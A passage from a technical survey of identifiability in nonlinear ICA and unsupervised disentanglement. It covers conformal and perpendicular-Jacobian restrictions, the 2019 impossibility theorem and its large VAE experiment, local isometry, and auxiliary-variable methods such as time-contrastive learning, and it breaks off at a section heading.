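The argument that independence is not enough makes three assumptions. First, the samples are independent draws from a single distribution, so the data can determine only the distribution of x. Second, the mixing may be any smooth invertible function, so if f is a candidate, f∘m is also a candidate for every smooth invertible m. Third, the factors are required only to be independent, so any m that keeps them independent is allowed. The swirl and the rotation of the Gaussians are both allowed for this reason, and both mix the factors.

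Further assumptions about the factors' distributions help little while the mixing function f is unrestricted, as the Gaussian recipe shows. The best-known impossibility theorem about disentanglement, from 2019, rests on the same premises. Dropping the assumption of independent sampling does help, because false factors that are independent at each moment may be dependent across moments or conditions. Later sections cover this approach. The other option is to restrict f.

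One early restriction assumes that the sources mix linearly and that each sensor's reading is then distorted separately, so that xᵢ = gᵢ((As)ᵢ). Taleb and Jutten proved in 1999 that this "post-nonlinear" model is identifiable. It suits microphones that saturate at high volume but is a poor fit for cameras.

### Maps that preserve angles

A conformal map can bend space, but it preserves angles. At each point its Jacobian is a rotation or reflection times a single number, so the map stretches equally in all directions. The example above is conformal because the columns of its matrix, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are perpendicular and equally long.

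Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that two factors mixed by a conformal map are identifiable up to a rotation, if one also knows where the map sends one point. Buchholz and colleagues removed both the rotation ambiguity and the need to know that point. They proved that for three or more factors, with at most one Gaussian factor and mild conditions on the densities, the data determine the factors up to order, sign, a shift and one common scale. The same holds for two factors if each has a bounded range and a density that is bounded above and away from zero on that range. These results are global, meaning that no conformal map gives a false solution.

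The proof for three or more factors uses a theorem of Liouville. In three or more dimensions, the only conformal maps from a space to itself are shifts, rotations, reflections, rescalings, inversions in a sphere, and combinations of these. Conformality, which is a condition on the derivatives at each point, therefore determines the whole map up to a few numbers. This also limits the result's usefulness, because few real mixtures have this form. The class of conformal maps is larger when the data have more dimensions than there are factors.

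Requiring the mixing function to preserve volume instead of angles does not make the factors identifiable. The swirl preserves area, so this restriction does not rule it out. Buchholz and colleagues prove that for practically any smooth factor density there is a continuous family of volume-preserving false solutions, even if the observer knows the density. They compare conformal maps to rigid solids and volume-preserving maps to fluids, which one can stir. For three factors, volume preservation places one condition on the nine partial derivatives at each point, and conformality places five.

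### Perpendicular influences

Independent mechanism analysis lies in between. Column i of the Jacobian is the direction in which the data move when factor i changes slightly. The method requires these columns to be perpendicular but lets their lengths differ. With three factors, this gives three conditions, one for each pair of columns. The motivation, which comes from causality research, is that the influence of one factor should not be tuned to that of another, just as speakers at a party do not choose their places to suit each other's effect on the microphones. Perpendicular columns fit this idea because directions picked at random in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

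The method measures departures from this ideal by a contrast,

c = Σᵢ log ‖∂f/∂sᵢ‖ − log |det J|,

which is zero if the columns are perpendicular and positive otherwise. In the uniform example the true mixing has c = 0. For the false factors, the columns point along (1, −y₂) and (0, 1) wherever x₁ is positive. At the first row of the table they meet at 106 degrees, and over the whole square the contrast averages about 0.13. So the contrast picks out the true solution. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* proves that this is general. If the true mixing satisfies the principle and the observed variables are dependent, every Darmois solution has a positive contrast. For conformal mixings the contrast also rules out the rotated-Gaussian solutions, apart from rotations that merely exchange non-Gaussian factors. In a test with 1,000 random mixings of two factors, every Darmois solution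 that a neural network learned had a contrast clearly above zero.

Selecting the solution with the lowest contrast relies on the true mixing having perpendicular columns. If the example is changed to x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂, a mixture that linear ICA can separate, the columns become (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the true solution has a contrast of ½ log 2, or about 0.35. Ranking x₂ among cases with equal x₁ again gives a false solution, with an average contrast of 0.13. A search for the lowest contrast would therefore select the false factors over the true ones.

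Some false solutions remain even after these two known families are excluded. For example, if the data are a round Gaussian cloud in the plane, east–west and north–south position are independent, but so are distance from the centre and compass bearing. Both coordinate systems have perpendicular axes everywhere. Buchholz and colleagues extend this to any smooth round distribution. In three dimensions, distance, latitude and longitude are independent wherever one places the poles. They regard these cases as exceptional, as Gaussian factors are in linear ICA, and conjecture that typical mixtures are identifiable.

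The identifiability result is local. It assumes that the mixing changes smoothly over time and that an observer knows the initial mixing and, at all times, how the mixing acts near the edge of the factors' range. If the columns of the mixing's Jacobian stay perpendicular throughout, the data determine the mixing at every later time. No such result holds for unrestricted functions, because a swirl can grow gradually in the middle of the square without changing the distribution of the data. Even with perpendicular columns, the result does not rule out a false solution that no smooth path connects to the true one, and it does not apply to an observer who has only data, because it requires knowing the initial mixing.

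*Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) still described the global question as unresolved, and Forré writes that perpendicular columns are not known to give full identifiability on their own. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) proves, under added assumptions, that the factors can be recovered globally, up to their order and a function of each factor alone. The mixing must be real-analytic, which means that a Taylor series describes it near every point. It must also remain invertible right up to the boundary when the factors are rescaled to fill a cube. The second condition excludes latitude and longitude, because the whole edge of the map at latitude 90 collapses to a single point, the pole.

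In their proof, Simon and colleagues compare two solutions using the map from the factors of one to those of the other. This map sends a cube to a cube, so it must send faces to faces and edges to edges. Since both solutions have perpendicular columns, the two sets of directions differ at each point by a rotation (or reflection), and along the edges of the cube that rotation can only reorder axes and flip signs. To extend this to the interior, they also assume that if the rotation does not change when the factors vary one at a time, it does not change when they vary together. This is the hardest of their assumptions to judge because it concerns how any two candidate solutions are related, and even a user who knew a good deal about the true mixing could not verify it.

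In return, the factors need not be independent, as long as every combination of their values can occur. For example, altitude and temperature are correlated, but a heated room can be at high altitude. In tests on synthetic data with three, six and nine factors, networks trained without the perpendicularity penalty fit the data as well as networks trained with it, but failed to recover the factors. Networks trained with the penalty often recovered the factors almost perfectly, and did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones.

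Simon and colleagues also connect the condition to variational autoencoders, whose usual design is known to favour perpendicular columns. They replaced the part responsible with a more flexible one but kept the pressure towards independence. On computer-drawn scenes, a disentanglement score that runs from 0 to 1 fell from 0.53 to 0.18. The original design's scores varied widely between runs, but the drop appeared on every measure and on a second data set.

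### Factors that touch only some of the data

Another family of restrictions limits which factors influence which observed variables. Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, require that each factor be the only one common to some set of observed variables. Suppose x₁ depends on s₁ and s₂, x₂ on s₁ and s₃, and x₃ on s₂ and s₃. Then s₁ is the only factor common to x₁ and x₂, and each of the other factors is the only one common to another pair. If the factors are independent and the partial derivatives vary enough across the data, a solution with no more dependencies than the true one must recover each factor separately, and this result holds globally. A related argument works for linear mixtures of Gaussian factors, because rotating a sparse matrix generally fills in its zeros. The two psychologists could have settled their dispute if they had been justified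 in assuming that each ability affects only some of the tests.

The uniform example violates this condition because both observed variables depend on both factors. In the Darmois solution, x₁ depends only on y₁, so there are three dependencies, while the true mixing has four. A search guided by the wrong restriction would again select the false factors.

Matthes and colleagues replace statistical independence with mechanistic independence, which defines factors by how they act on the data. In the strictest version, no two factors affect the same observed variable, as when each object in a picture controls its own pixels. Shadows, reflections and partly hidden objects violate this condition. A weaker version lets the sets of affected variables overlap as long as neither contains the other, which fails if, for example, an object is visible only in a mirror. A third version requires the table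 of which factors influence which variables to be strictly sparser for the true factors than for any other choice of axes. For one-dimensional factors, this condition can fail only if a factor shares more than half of its pixels with others.

For each version, they prove that the factors separate in a neighbourhood of every point, provided that no factor splits into smaller ones of the same kind. A further theorem extends this to the whole space if, among other conditions, the possible factor values form a region without holes that stays connected when one factor is held constant. A factor may have several dimensions, such as all the properties of one object, in which case the guarantee is block identifiability. Requiring perpendicular columns does not identify the factors in this setting. Matthes and colleagues note that, without assumptions about the factors' distribution, even maps that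 preserve all distances leave the factors mixed by a linear transformation and a shift. Simon and colleagues avoid this only by assuming that all combinations of factor values occur.

These theorems are about exact solutions, which are difficult to find. The sparsest-table condition is intractable to optimise, so Matthes and colleagues trained networks with a substitute penalty. The penalty worked when the factors' effects overlapped little, but training ended in bad solutions more often as the overlap grew.

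Nguyen and Fu let every factor influence every observed variable and do not require the factors to be independent. They instead assume diversity, meaning that the observed variables respond to the factors in sufficiently different ways, and that each factor strongly raises at least one variable and strongly lowers at least one other. Then, among all models that fit the data and keep the total influence on each variable under a cap, the one whose Jacobian spans the largest volume recovers the factors across their whole range. This result requires at least twice as many observed variables as factors, so it cannot apply to the uniform example, but images easily have enough variables.

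### Checking the restriction against data

We can sometimes use data to refute a restriction on the mixing. For example, if no conformal map of independent factors produces the observed distribution, then either the mixing was not conformal or the factors were not independent. In three or more dimensions, there are so few conformal maps that most data would not fit any conformal map of independent factors.

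A perfect fit does not show that an assumption about the mixing is true. If a conformal map f fits the data perfectly, so does f∘m, where m is a rotated-Gaussian map or a swirl suited to the factors' distribution, and f∘m is in general not conformal. The data would have been the same if f∘m were the real mixing, so no sample, however large, can show that the real mixing was conformal. The same holds for perpendicular columns and for sparsity, where we can count the dependencies in a fitted model but not in the process that generated the data.

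More flexible model classes are also harder to refute. If the factors may be dependent, requiring only that the mixing function's Jacobian have perpendicular columns does not rule out any data distribution. The identity map meets this requirement and fits any data, with the observed variables themselves as the factors.

Manring and Huang (2026), in *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, found a case where this flexibility can be measured. They assume that the mixing and its inverse are real-analytic, and that the factors all share one known distribution whose density has a kink, such as the Laplace distribution with its sharp peak. An analytic map is too smooth to create a kink or to remove one. The recovered factors must therefore have their kinks exactly where the true factors do, and since the kinks of sᵢ lie on flat sheets where sᵢ is constant, some recovered factor must be constant on those sheets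 as well. From there the proof shows that the factors are identifiable up to order, sign and a shift. The shape of the distributions is informative again, because the mixing can no longer reshape them freely. (The uniform density has no kink inside its range, so the theorem does not cover the earlier example.)

In their experiments with 25 Laplace factors, the average correlation between true and recovered factors was 0.92 to 0.95, compared with about 0.42 for Gaussian factors. When they cut off the tails of the Laplace distribution at ±2, the correlation fell to about 0.40, even though the theorem still applies. They attribute the drop to the ability of analytic functions to approximate any smooth function, including the false solutions, as closely as one likes on a bounded region. The theorem rules out only exact false solutions, so a trained network can still learn a close approximation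 to one. They conclude that a guarantee for such a flexible class is of no use to someone who hopes the class will approximate whatever the real mixing is, and that users must know something substantive about how their data arose.

They also trained ten networks from different random starts on the daily stock returns of 15 companies. The factors from different runs had an average correlation of 0.87 with Laplace factors and 0.52 with Gaussian factors. This would be expected if the Laplace model were right, but the correlations measure only agreement between runs, and ten networks that share a wrong assumption about the mixing can also agree on the wrong factors.

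## The 2019 proof that unsupervised disentanglement needs inductive biases

In the late 2010s, most disentanglement research used variational autoencoders with an extra penalty, which usually encouraged the latent variables to be independent. Scores on image benchmarks kept rising, although nonlinear ICA theory gave no reason to expect independent latent variables to match the true factors. Locatello and colleagues addressed this discrepancy in 2019 with a theorem and a large experiment.

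### The theorem and its construction

Let s = (s₁, …, s_d) be two or more factors whose joint density is a product of separate densities, p(s) = p(s₁)⋯p(s_d). The theorem states that there are infinitely many bijections m, from the set of possible values of s to itself, such that

- m(s) has the same distribution as s, and
- ∂mᵢ/∂sⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, at almost every point.

The second condition means that a change in any single factor changes every coordinate of m(s), so s and m(s) are completely entangled.

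Suppose that a method receives data x = f(s) and returns a representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to s. The factors t = m(s), mixed by f∘m⁻¹, would have produced the same data, and the representation is entangled with respect to t. Since the method has only x, it returns the same representation whether s or t generated the data, so it is wrong in one of the two cases. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) add in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this holds even with infinite data, which would be enough for a nearest-neighbour classifier with labels to converge on the right answer. Noise in the observations makes no difference, because the argument changes only the factors.

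As in the previous section's rotated-Gaussian construction, the map m converts the factors to independent Gaussians, multiplies them by an orthogonal matrix A, and undoes the conversion. By the chain rule, ∂mᵢ/∂sⱼ is Aᵢⱼ times a positive number, so m entangles all the factors as long as A has no zero entries.

Locatello and colleagues construct such matrices as A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a unit vector with first entry √α and all other entries equal. Every α between 0 and ½ gives a different matrix with no zero entries, and so a different m.

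A 45-degree rotation also works for two factors that are uniform on [0, 1], if it is applied on the Gaussian scale. For example, the pair (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0) on that scale, the rotation takes it to (0.906, 0.906), and the Gaussian distribution function turns that into (0.818, 0.818).

| True factors s | Entangled factors m(s) |
|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (0.818, 0.818) |
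| (0.5, 0.9) | (0.182, 0.818) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.965) |

The map m leaves (0.5, 0.5) fixed because that point corresponds to the origin, the centre of the rotation. Increasing s₁ alone from there increases both coordinates of m(s), while increasing s₂ alone decreases the first and increases the second. Yet m(s) is uniformly distributed on the unit square, as s is.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen had already proved in 1999 that independent factors are not unique. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge this and call their result "perhaps unsurprisingly" negative. They claim that their new contribution is an explicit pair of latent spaces in which each variable in one depends on every variable in the other. This is the opposite of what researchers meant by disentanglement.

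The theorem covers only independent factors. Locatello et al. expect a similar result for dependent ones, and it might be proved by first using the Darmois construction to turn dependent factors into independent ones. More importantly, the theorem concerns arbitrary generative models, whereas real images may come from a much narrower class of mixing functions, which would rule out some or all of the entangled alternatives. So the theorem does not show that a particular method must fail on a particular data set.

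### Why the method and the data both need a bias

Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement needs inductive biases "on both the models and the data". A method needs one because something has to make it select s over m(s). The need for a bias in the data is less obvious.

Two hypothetical studios photograph a lamp, and in each a technician sets two dials independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1. In the ordinary studio, one dial sets the lamp's position and the other its brightness. In the rewired studio, the wiring applies m to the dial settings before they reach the lamp, so dials at 0.9 and 0.5 give position 0.818 and brightness 0.818. The photographs from the two studios have the same distribution. A method biased towards position and brightness recovers the dial settings in the ordinary studio but entangles them in the rewired one. A method with the opposite bias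 does the reverse, so a bias helps only when it matches how the data were generated.

It is reasonable to see position and brightness as the sensible description of both collections, and so to have no interest in recovering the rewired studio's dials. But doing so means giving up the idea that the factors are simply whatever independent variables generated the data. "Sensible" then needs a definite meaning, such as that each factor changes the picture in its own way, and whoever designs the method has to build that meaning in.

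### Twelve thousand models

The experiment tested how well the popular methods did in practice. In a variational autoencoder, an encoder network turns each image x into a Gaussian distribution q(z|x) over latent variables z, and a decoder network reconstructs the image from a sample of z. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, to keep the encoder's output close to a fixed distribution p(z), usually independent standard Gaussians. The standard model has β = 1.

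Locatello and colleagues compared six variants. The β-VAE raises β above 1, which limits how much information the latent variables can carry. AnnealedVAE loosens that limit gradually during training, so the network can learn one factor at a time, starting with the one that most improves reconstruction. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise the total correlation of the latent variables, a measure of their joint dependence. They differ in how they estimate it. DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II push the covariance matrix of the latent variables towards the identity.

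All six methods encourage independent latent variables. Since the components of m(s) are exactly as independent as those of s, encouraging independence can't select the true factors. If these methods disentangle anything, some other feature of the networks or the images must be responsible.

The researchers trained every variant at six regularisation strengths on seven image data sets, with 50 random seeds each, for a total of 12,600 models. The data sets included dSprites, a set of simple white shapes that vary in position, size and rotation, and three versions of it with added colour or background. All the models had the same network architecture and ten latent variables. Because the true factors were known for every image, the researchers could score the results with six published metrics.

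One of these, the mutual information gap, compares how much information the latent variables carry about each factor. For each factor, it subtracts the second-highest amount from the highest and divides the result by the factor's entropy. The score is the average over the factors, and it is 1 when each factor has one latent variable that determines it and no other variable carries information about it.

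On average, the choice among the six methods explained 37 per cent of the variance in scores, and method and regularisation strength together explained 59 per cent. The other 41 per cent came from the random seed, so a run with a bad setting often beat a run with a good one because of its seed. No method was consistently best across data sets and metrics.

Stronger regularisation generally made the dimensions of samples from the encoder less dependent on each other, as intended. But researchers normally use the mean of the encoder's distribution as the representation, and for most methods the dimensions of the mean became more correlated as regularisation increased. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which directly constrains the covariance of the means.

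Models with higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably make it possible to learn later tasks from fewer labelled examples, which had been one of the main arguments for pursuing disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues measured this by training classifiers to predict the true factors from each representation, then dividing their accuracy with 100 labelled examples by their accuracy with 10,000. They acknowledge that the result is weak evidence against disentanglement itself, because few of the models were well disentangled. They also did not test other possible benefits, such as interpretability and fairness.

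Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) came to the same conclusions in an extended study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, which covered more than 14,000 models, eight data sets and seven metrics. They also found that the metrics sometimes give conflicting results about which models are disentangled, partly because they use different definitions and partly because they estimate the relationship between factors and latent variables in different ways.

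### Choosing a model without labels

Runs vary so much that a user who has trained 50 models needs a way to choose among them. All six metrics require the true factors, or at least many labels, and a user who had those would not need an unsupervised method.

Quantities that can be computed without labels, such as the reconstruction error or the training objective, showed no consistent relationship with the disentanglement scores. The theorem gives reason to expect this, because entangled and disentangled solutions can fit the data equally well.

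Another option is to find good settings on a labeled data set and reuse them elsewhere. Locatello and colleagues simulated this 10,000 times. In each trial, they picked the setting that scored best for one seed, one metric and one data set, and compared it with a randomly chosen model. The table shows the share of trials in which the picked setting did at least as well.

| | Same data set | Different data set |
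|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

The top left figure is of little use to a user without labels, because it requires labels for the same data. On new data, the advantage over a random choice nearly disappears. Even with a good setting, the user cannot tell a good seed from a bad one.

In their commentary, Locatello and colleagues mention a heuristic by Duan and colleagues (2019) that selects models by their stability across runs. This stability is worth checking, but it is evidence of statistical rather than structural identifiability.

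However, Locatello (2021) reports in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* that labels for 0.01 to 0.5 per cent of the data, even imprecise ones, were enough to train and select disentangled models on seven data sets. For a million images, that would be 100 to 5,000 labels.

### Why variational autoencoders sometimes succeed

Some variational autoencoders align their latent variables with the true factors far more often than chance would allow, even though, with a standard Gaussian prior and an unrestricted encoder, one can rotate the latent space and adjust both networks to match without changing the training objective. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the alignment to the design of the usual encoder, which saves computation by outputting only a mean and a variance for each latent variable and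 no covariances. The noise it adds to each variable is therefore independent of the noise added to the others.

The effect is easiest to see with a linear decoder and two latent variables. Let c₁ and c₂ be the columns of the decoder's matrix, and σ₁² and σ₂² the variances of the noise. The noise adds an expected error of

‖c₁‖²σ₁² + ‖c₂‖²σ₂²

to the reconstruction. The divergence term in the objective prevents the encoder from making all the noise tiny. To a good approximation it sets a budget for the product σ₁²σ₂². If that product is 1, the error is smallest when both terms are equal, and its minimum is 2‖c₁‖‖c₂‖. Rotating the latent space changes the lengths of the columns but not the area of the parallelogram they span. For a given area, the product of the lengths is smallest when the columns are perpendicular. Training therefore favours perpendicular columns, and so does the contrast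 of independent mechanism analysis, which compares the same two quantities.

Rolínek and colleagues work through an example in which the decoder's columns, (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1), meet at 109 degrees and the minimum error is 24.5. Rotating the latent space by 45 degrees reduces the angle to 26 degrees and raises the minimum error to 52.4. A rotation that made the columns perpendicular would lower the minimum to about 23.2.

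For nonlinear decoders, the same argument applies to the Jacobian at each point, provided the noise on the variables in use is small. In the tests, this simplification was accurate for at least 90 per cent of training. On dSprites, a β-VAE reached an average disentanglement score of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the encoder could also output covariances, which restores the freedom to rotate, the score fell to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder with no noise. Simon and colleagues later reproduced this effect on other images.

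Principal component analysis also picks perpendicular directions and has the same weakness. If two perpendicular columns are equally long, every rotation keeps them perpendicular and equally long, so the objective has the same value for every rotation. More generally, the mechanism finds the directions that dominate the variation in the pixels, which need not be the intended factors.

Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, tested whether the standard benchmarks suit this preference. They altered every image in dSprites and Shapes3D slightly, in a way that depended on its factors. The factors stayed the same, but the directions of greatest local variation now mixed them. The leading variational autoencoders had the same bias as before, but it no longer suited the data, and they failed to disentangle the images. A method that relies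 on the order of samples in time performed as well as before, so the changes had not made the factors unrecoverable.

*Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) traces the fit between method and data to pixel distances. After a shape moves, the new image usually overlaps the old one more if the move was small, so distances between images roughly follow distances between factors. The best methods again failed on a data set built to break this relationship. Changing the reconstruction loss to reflect the true factors restored disentanglement, but this requires knowing the factors. The paper calls the disentanglement of such models "largely accidental". High scores on the old benchmarks are therefore poor evidence of how a method will perform on new data.

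### Mixing functions that preserve distances

A deliberately chosen bias might work better than an accidental one. In *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021) proposed local isometry, which means that a small step in any direction in the factors produces a step of the same size in the data. Equivalently, the Jacobian J of the map from factors to data satisfies JᵀJ = I. This is stricter than the conformal condition, which lets the amount of stretching vary from place to place.

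A white square that slides across a black image meets the condition. Each small step turns a strip of pixels white on one side and a strip black on the other, and the strips are the same size wherever the square is. If the square also grows, the condition fails, because a larger square changes more pixels when it moves.

Horan and colleagues combine two older algorithms, Hessian eigenmaps and linear ICA. Hessian eigenmaps fits a flat patch to each image's nearest neighbours and joins the patches into a single map. Given enough samples from a connected region, it recovers the factors up to a linear transformation. Linear ICA then removes that transformation, provided the factors are not Gaussian. The theorem also allows the distance-preserving coordinates to be rescaled versions of the factors, so position can be measured in metres or on a logarithmic scale.

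The result is compatible with the 2019 theorem because m distorts distances. In the table for the 45-degree rotation, the steps from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.5) and from (0.9, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.9) both have length 0.4. After applying m, their lengths are 0.45 and 0.35. If the mixing x = f(s) preserves distances, then f∘m⁻¹ does not, so the assumption rules it out. The exception is a mixing that preserves distances once the factors are on a Gaussian scale. In that case m is a pure rotation, which also preserves distances, so the result needs the non-Gaussian condition.

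Horan and colleagues tested the method on eight sets of 3,000 realistic pictures produced by the image generator StyleGAN. Each set varied in two known ways, such as a cat's pose and the colour of its fur. The method recovered both factors in all eight sets, while the autoencoders they tried did no better than principal component analysis. On one set of cats, the method's average correlation with the true factors was 0.97, compared with 0.39 for one of the autoencoders.

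These conditions were favourable. Three thousand images sample two factors very densely, and covering ten factors equally densely would take an astronomical number of images. With sparser samples, noise can make the algorithm's results wrong. The directions of variation also came from a principal component analysis inside the generator, and factors chosen by people might fit the assumption less well. Horan and colleagues note that almost any smooth family of images has some set of coordinates that nearly preserves distances. Whether those coordinates are the factors one wants remains an open question in each application.

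### Unsupervised disentanglement in 2025 and 2026

Recent theory mostly accepts the 2019 result and replaces accidental biases with stated ones, as Matthes and colleagues do with mechanistic independence. Simon and colleagues write that their theorem on perpendicular influences "directly challenges the widely accepted impossibility result". But the two theorems do not conflict, because Locatello and colleagues allow any generative model, whereas Simon and colleagues exclude every model whose factors do not act in perpendicular directions, and m generally turns a model they allow into one they exclude.

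Their more interesting proposal is to treat perpendicular influence as the definition of a factor, rather than an assumption about factors people have already named. This answers the objection about the two studios by defining "sensible". But some familiar factors no longer qualify. For instance, an object's size and its distance from the camera change a picture in almost the same way, so their influences are far from perpendicular, though most people would count them as two factors.

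Nelson and colleagues, a group that includes Locatello, relax the assumption that the mixing preserves distances exactly and instead bound how much it may stretch or shrink them. If the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, and an autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly with a decoder that obeys a similar bound, then linear ICA on its latent variables recovers the factors approximately, with an error that depends on how loose the bounds are. In practice, this means training an ordinary autoencoder with weight decay, which penalizes large weights and so limits how much the decoder can stretch distances, and then running ICA.

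This recipe averaged 0.65 across four image data sets for modularity, the degree to which each latent variable encodes only one factor. The autoencoder alone scored 0.39, and the best specialised method in the comparison, a β-VAE, scored 0.59. But the recipe scored 0.40 for encoding each factor in only one variable, below the β-VAE's 0.55 and β-TCVAE's 0.59. Its modularity was also lower than β-TCVAE's, 0.44 against 0.51, on the only data set of real photographs, which show a robot arm. As is customary, the comparison used labels to choose each method's best model, so it shows what the recipe can achieve, but not that someone without labels would find the right model.

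Nelson and colleagues also applied ICA to a large existing network for microscope images of cells, where nobody knows the true factors. They used a classifier to predict whether cells had undergone a genetic change, and tested it on batches it had not seen. Compared with whitening alone, ICA raised the average score for each of six genes by between 0.004 and 0.025, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A random rotation did not produce a similar gain. The classifier used decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time and so depend on the choice of axes. The ICA axes were evidently more useful for this task than arbitrary ones, but this doesn't show that they are the factors that generated the images.

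## Auxiliary variables: recovery from changes in the factors' distributions

The ordinary studio and the rewired studio produce the same photographs only because both technicians set their dials uniformly every day. Suppose that on Tuesdays they keep the first dial below one half, and that each photograph carries its date. Position and brightness are still independent on Tuesdays in the ordinary studio. In the rewired studio, both are sums, on the Gaussian scale, of the same two variables, one of which is no longer Gaussian, so the Darmois-Skitovich theorem implies that they are dependent. The two collections now differ, and a method that uses the dates can exploit the difference.

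The date is an auxiliary variable, an observed quantity u that changes the distributions of the factors. The theory assumes that the factors are independent given u and that the mixing function f is the same for every u. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023), in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning*, explain that u helps by adding constraints, because the recovered factors must be independent at every value of u, not just on average. A Darmois construction built from Monday's photographs uses Monday's ranks, so its outputs will generally not be independent when it is applied to Tuesday's photographs.

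### Telling segments apart

Linear ICA had used changing variances since the 1990s. *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) extended the idea to nonlinear mixtures. Its method, time-contrastive learning, cuts a recording into segments, labels each observation x with its segment number, and trains a neural network to predict that number from x alone. The network's last hidden layer computes n features h(x), and a logistic classifier on top turns them into segment probabilities. After training, the user discards the classifier and keeps the features.

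It is not obvious that these features have anything to do with the factors. The proof assumes that in segment τ the log-density of factor i is λᵢ(τ)q(sᵢ) plus a constant, where q is a fixed function and only the number λᵢ(τ) changes from segment to segment. For a zero-mean Gaussian, q(s) = −s²/2 and λ is one divided by the variance. The log-density of an observation is then

log p_τ(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ(τ)q(sᵢ) + log |det J(x)| − log Z(τ),

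where J is the Jacobian of the inverse of f, and Z(τ) makes the density integrate to one. The Jacobian term is what defeats the eigenvalue proof when the mixing is curved. Here it depends on x but not on the segment, so subtracting the log-density for segment 1 removes it:

log p_τ(x) − log p₁(x) = Σᵢ [λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1)] q(sᵢ) + a constant for each τ.

If the segments are equally long, Bayes' rule implies that the log-ratio of a perfectly trained classifier's probabilities for segments τ and 1 equals the difference on the left side. Because the classifier is logistic, this log-ratio is also a linear function of the features h(x). So linear functions of the features equal linear functions of the q(sᵢ). If the matrix of differences λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1) has rank n, solving these equations gives the q(sᵢ) as a linear transformation of the features plus a constant.

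### Two factors in three segments

Take two zero-mean Gaussian factors and three equally long segments, in which their variances are (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4). Raising a Gaussian's variance from 1 to 4 changes its log-density at s by s²/2 − s²/8 − log 2, so

log p₂(x) − log p₁(x) = 0.375s₁² − 0.693

log p₃(x) − log p₁(x) = 0.375s₂² − 0.693

for any smooth invertible mixing. The table gives the probabilities that a perfect classifier would assign to three observations.

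| True factors (s₁, s₂) | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Squares (s₁², s₂²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 25.2% | 56.5% | 18.3% | (4, 1) |
| (−2, 1) | 25.2% | 56.5% | 18.3% | (4, 1) |
| (0.5, 2) | 26.4% | 14.5% | 59.1% | (0.25, 4) |

In the first row, log(56.5/25.2) is 0.807. Adding 0.693 and dividing by 0.375 gives 4, the square of s₁. An observer would not know 0.693 and 0.375, because they depend on the hidden variances, and so would learn each square only up to a scale and a shift.

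The observer also would not know that each segment changes only one variance. If the third segment had variances (4, 4), the second log-ratio would contain 0.375(s₁² + s₂²), a mixture of the squares. Hyvärinen and Morioka therefore finish with linear ICA, which can separate the squares because they are independent and not Gaussian. In the three-segment example, this step should use one segment at a time, because the squares have a covariance of −1 across the whole recording. The covariance is negative because one variance is high only when the other is low.

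The first two rows of the table are identical, so the classifier cannot recover the factors' signs. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that the data still determine the signs, up to one choice per factor. The points where s₁ = 0 form a surface that divides the space of observations in two, and because f is invertible, s₁ is positive everywhere on one side and negative on the other. Labelling one side positive recovers either s₁ or −s₁ everywhere. They add that this step may be very difficult in practice.

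They tested the method on neural-network mixtures of 20 Laplace-distributed factors whose scales changed from segment to segment. It recovered the factors' absolute values reasonably well from nonlinear mixtures, but the three comparison methods did not. Accuracy rose with the number of segments and fell with the number of layers in the mixing network.

### From time to any auxiliary variable

Some signals have a fixed distribution, but their successive values depend on each other. In 2017 Hyvärinen and Morioka proposed permutation-contrastive learning for this case. A classifier learns to tell pairs of consecutive observations, x(t) and x(t−1), from pairs in which the second observation comes from a random time. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019) note in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* that this method can recover factors with identical distributions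 if their dependence over time is sufficiently non-Gaussian. Gaussian factors need different autocorrelations, as in the linear case.

Their own paper combines the two methods. The auxiliary variable u may be a segment number, the time itself, the previous observation or something unrelated to time, such as a class label. The procedure, generalised contrastive learning, has three steps:

1. Collect the true pairs (x, u).
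2. Make a second data set by shuffling the values of u among the observations.
3. Train a classifier to tell true pairs from shuffled ones, with log-odds of the form r(x, u) = Σᵢ ψᵢ(hᵢ(x), u).

The form of r encodes the assumption that the factors are independent given u. Each feature hᵢ(x) may interact with u in any way through its own function ψᵢ, but the features may not interact with one another. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the log-odds converge to log p(x|u) − log p(x). Both terms contain the same log |det J(x)|, so it cancels again.

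By the theorem, the features are then the true factors up to their order and an invertible function of each, which is called component-wise identifiability. The theorem requires h to be smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse, and u to have a varied enough effect on the factors.

### The variability assumption

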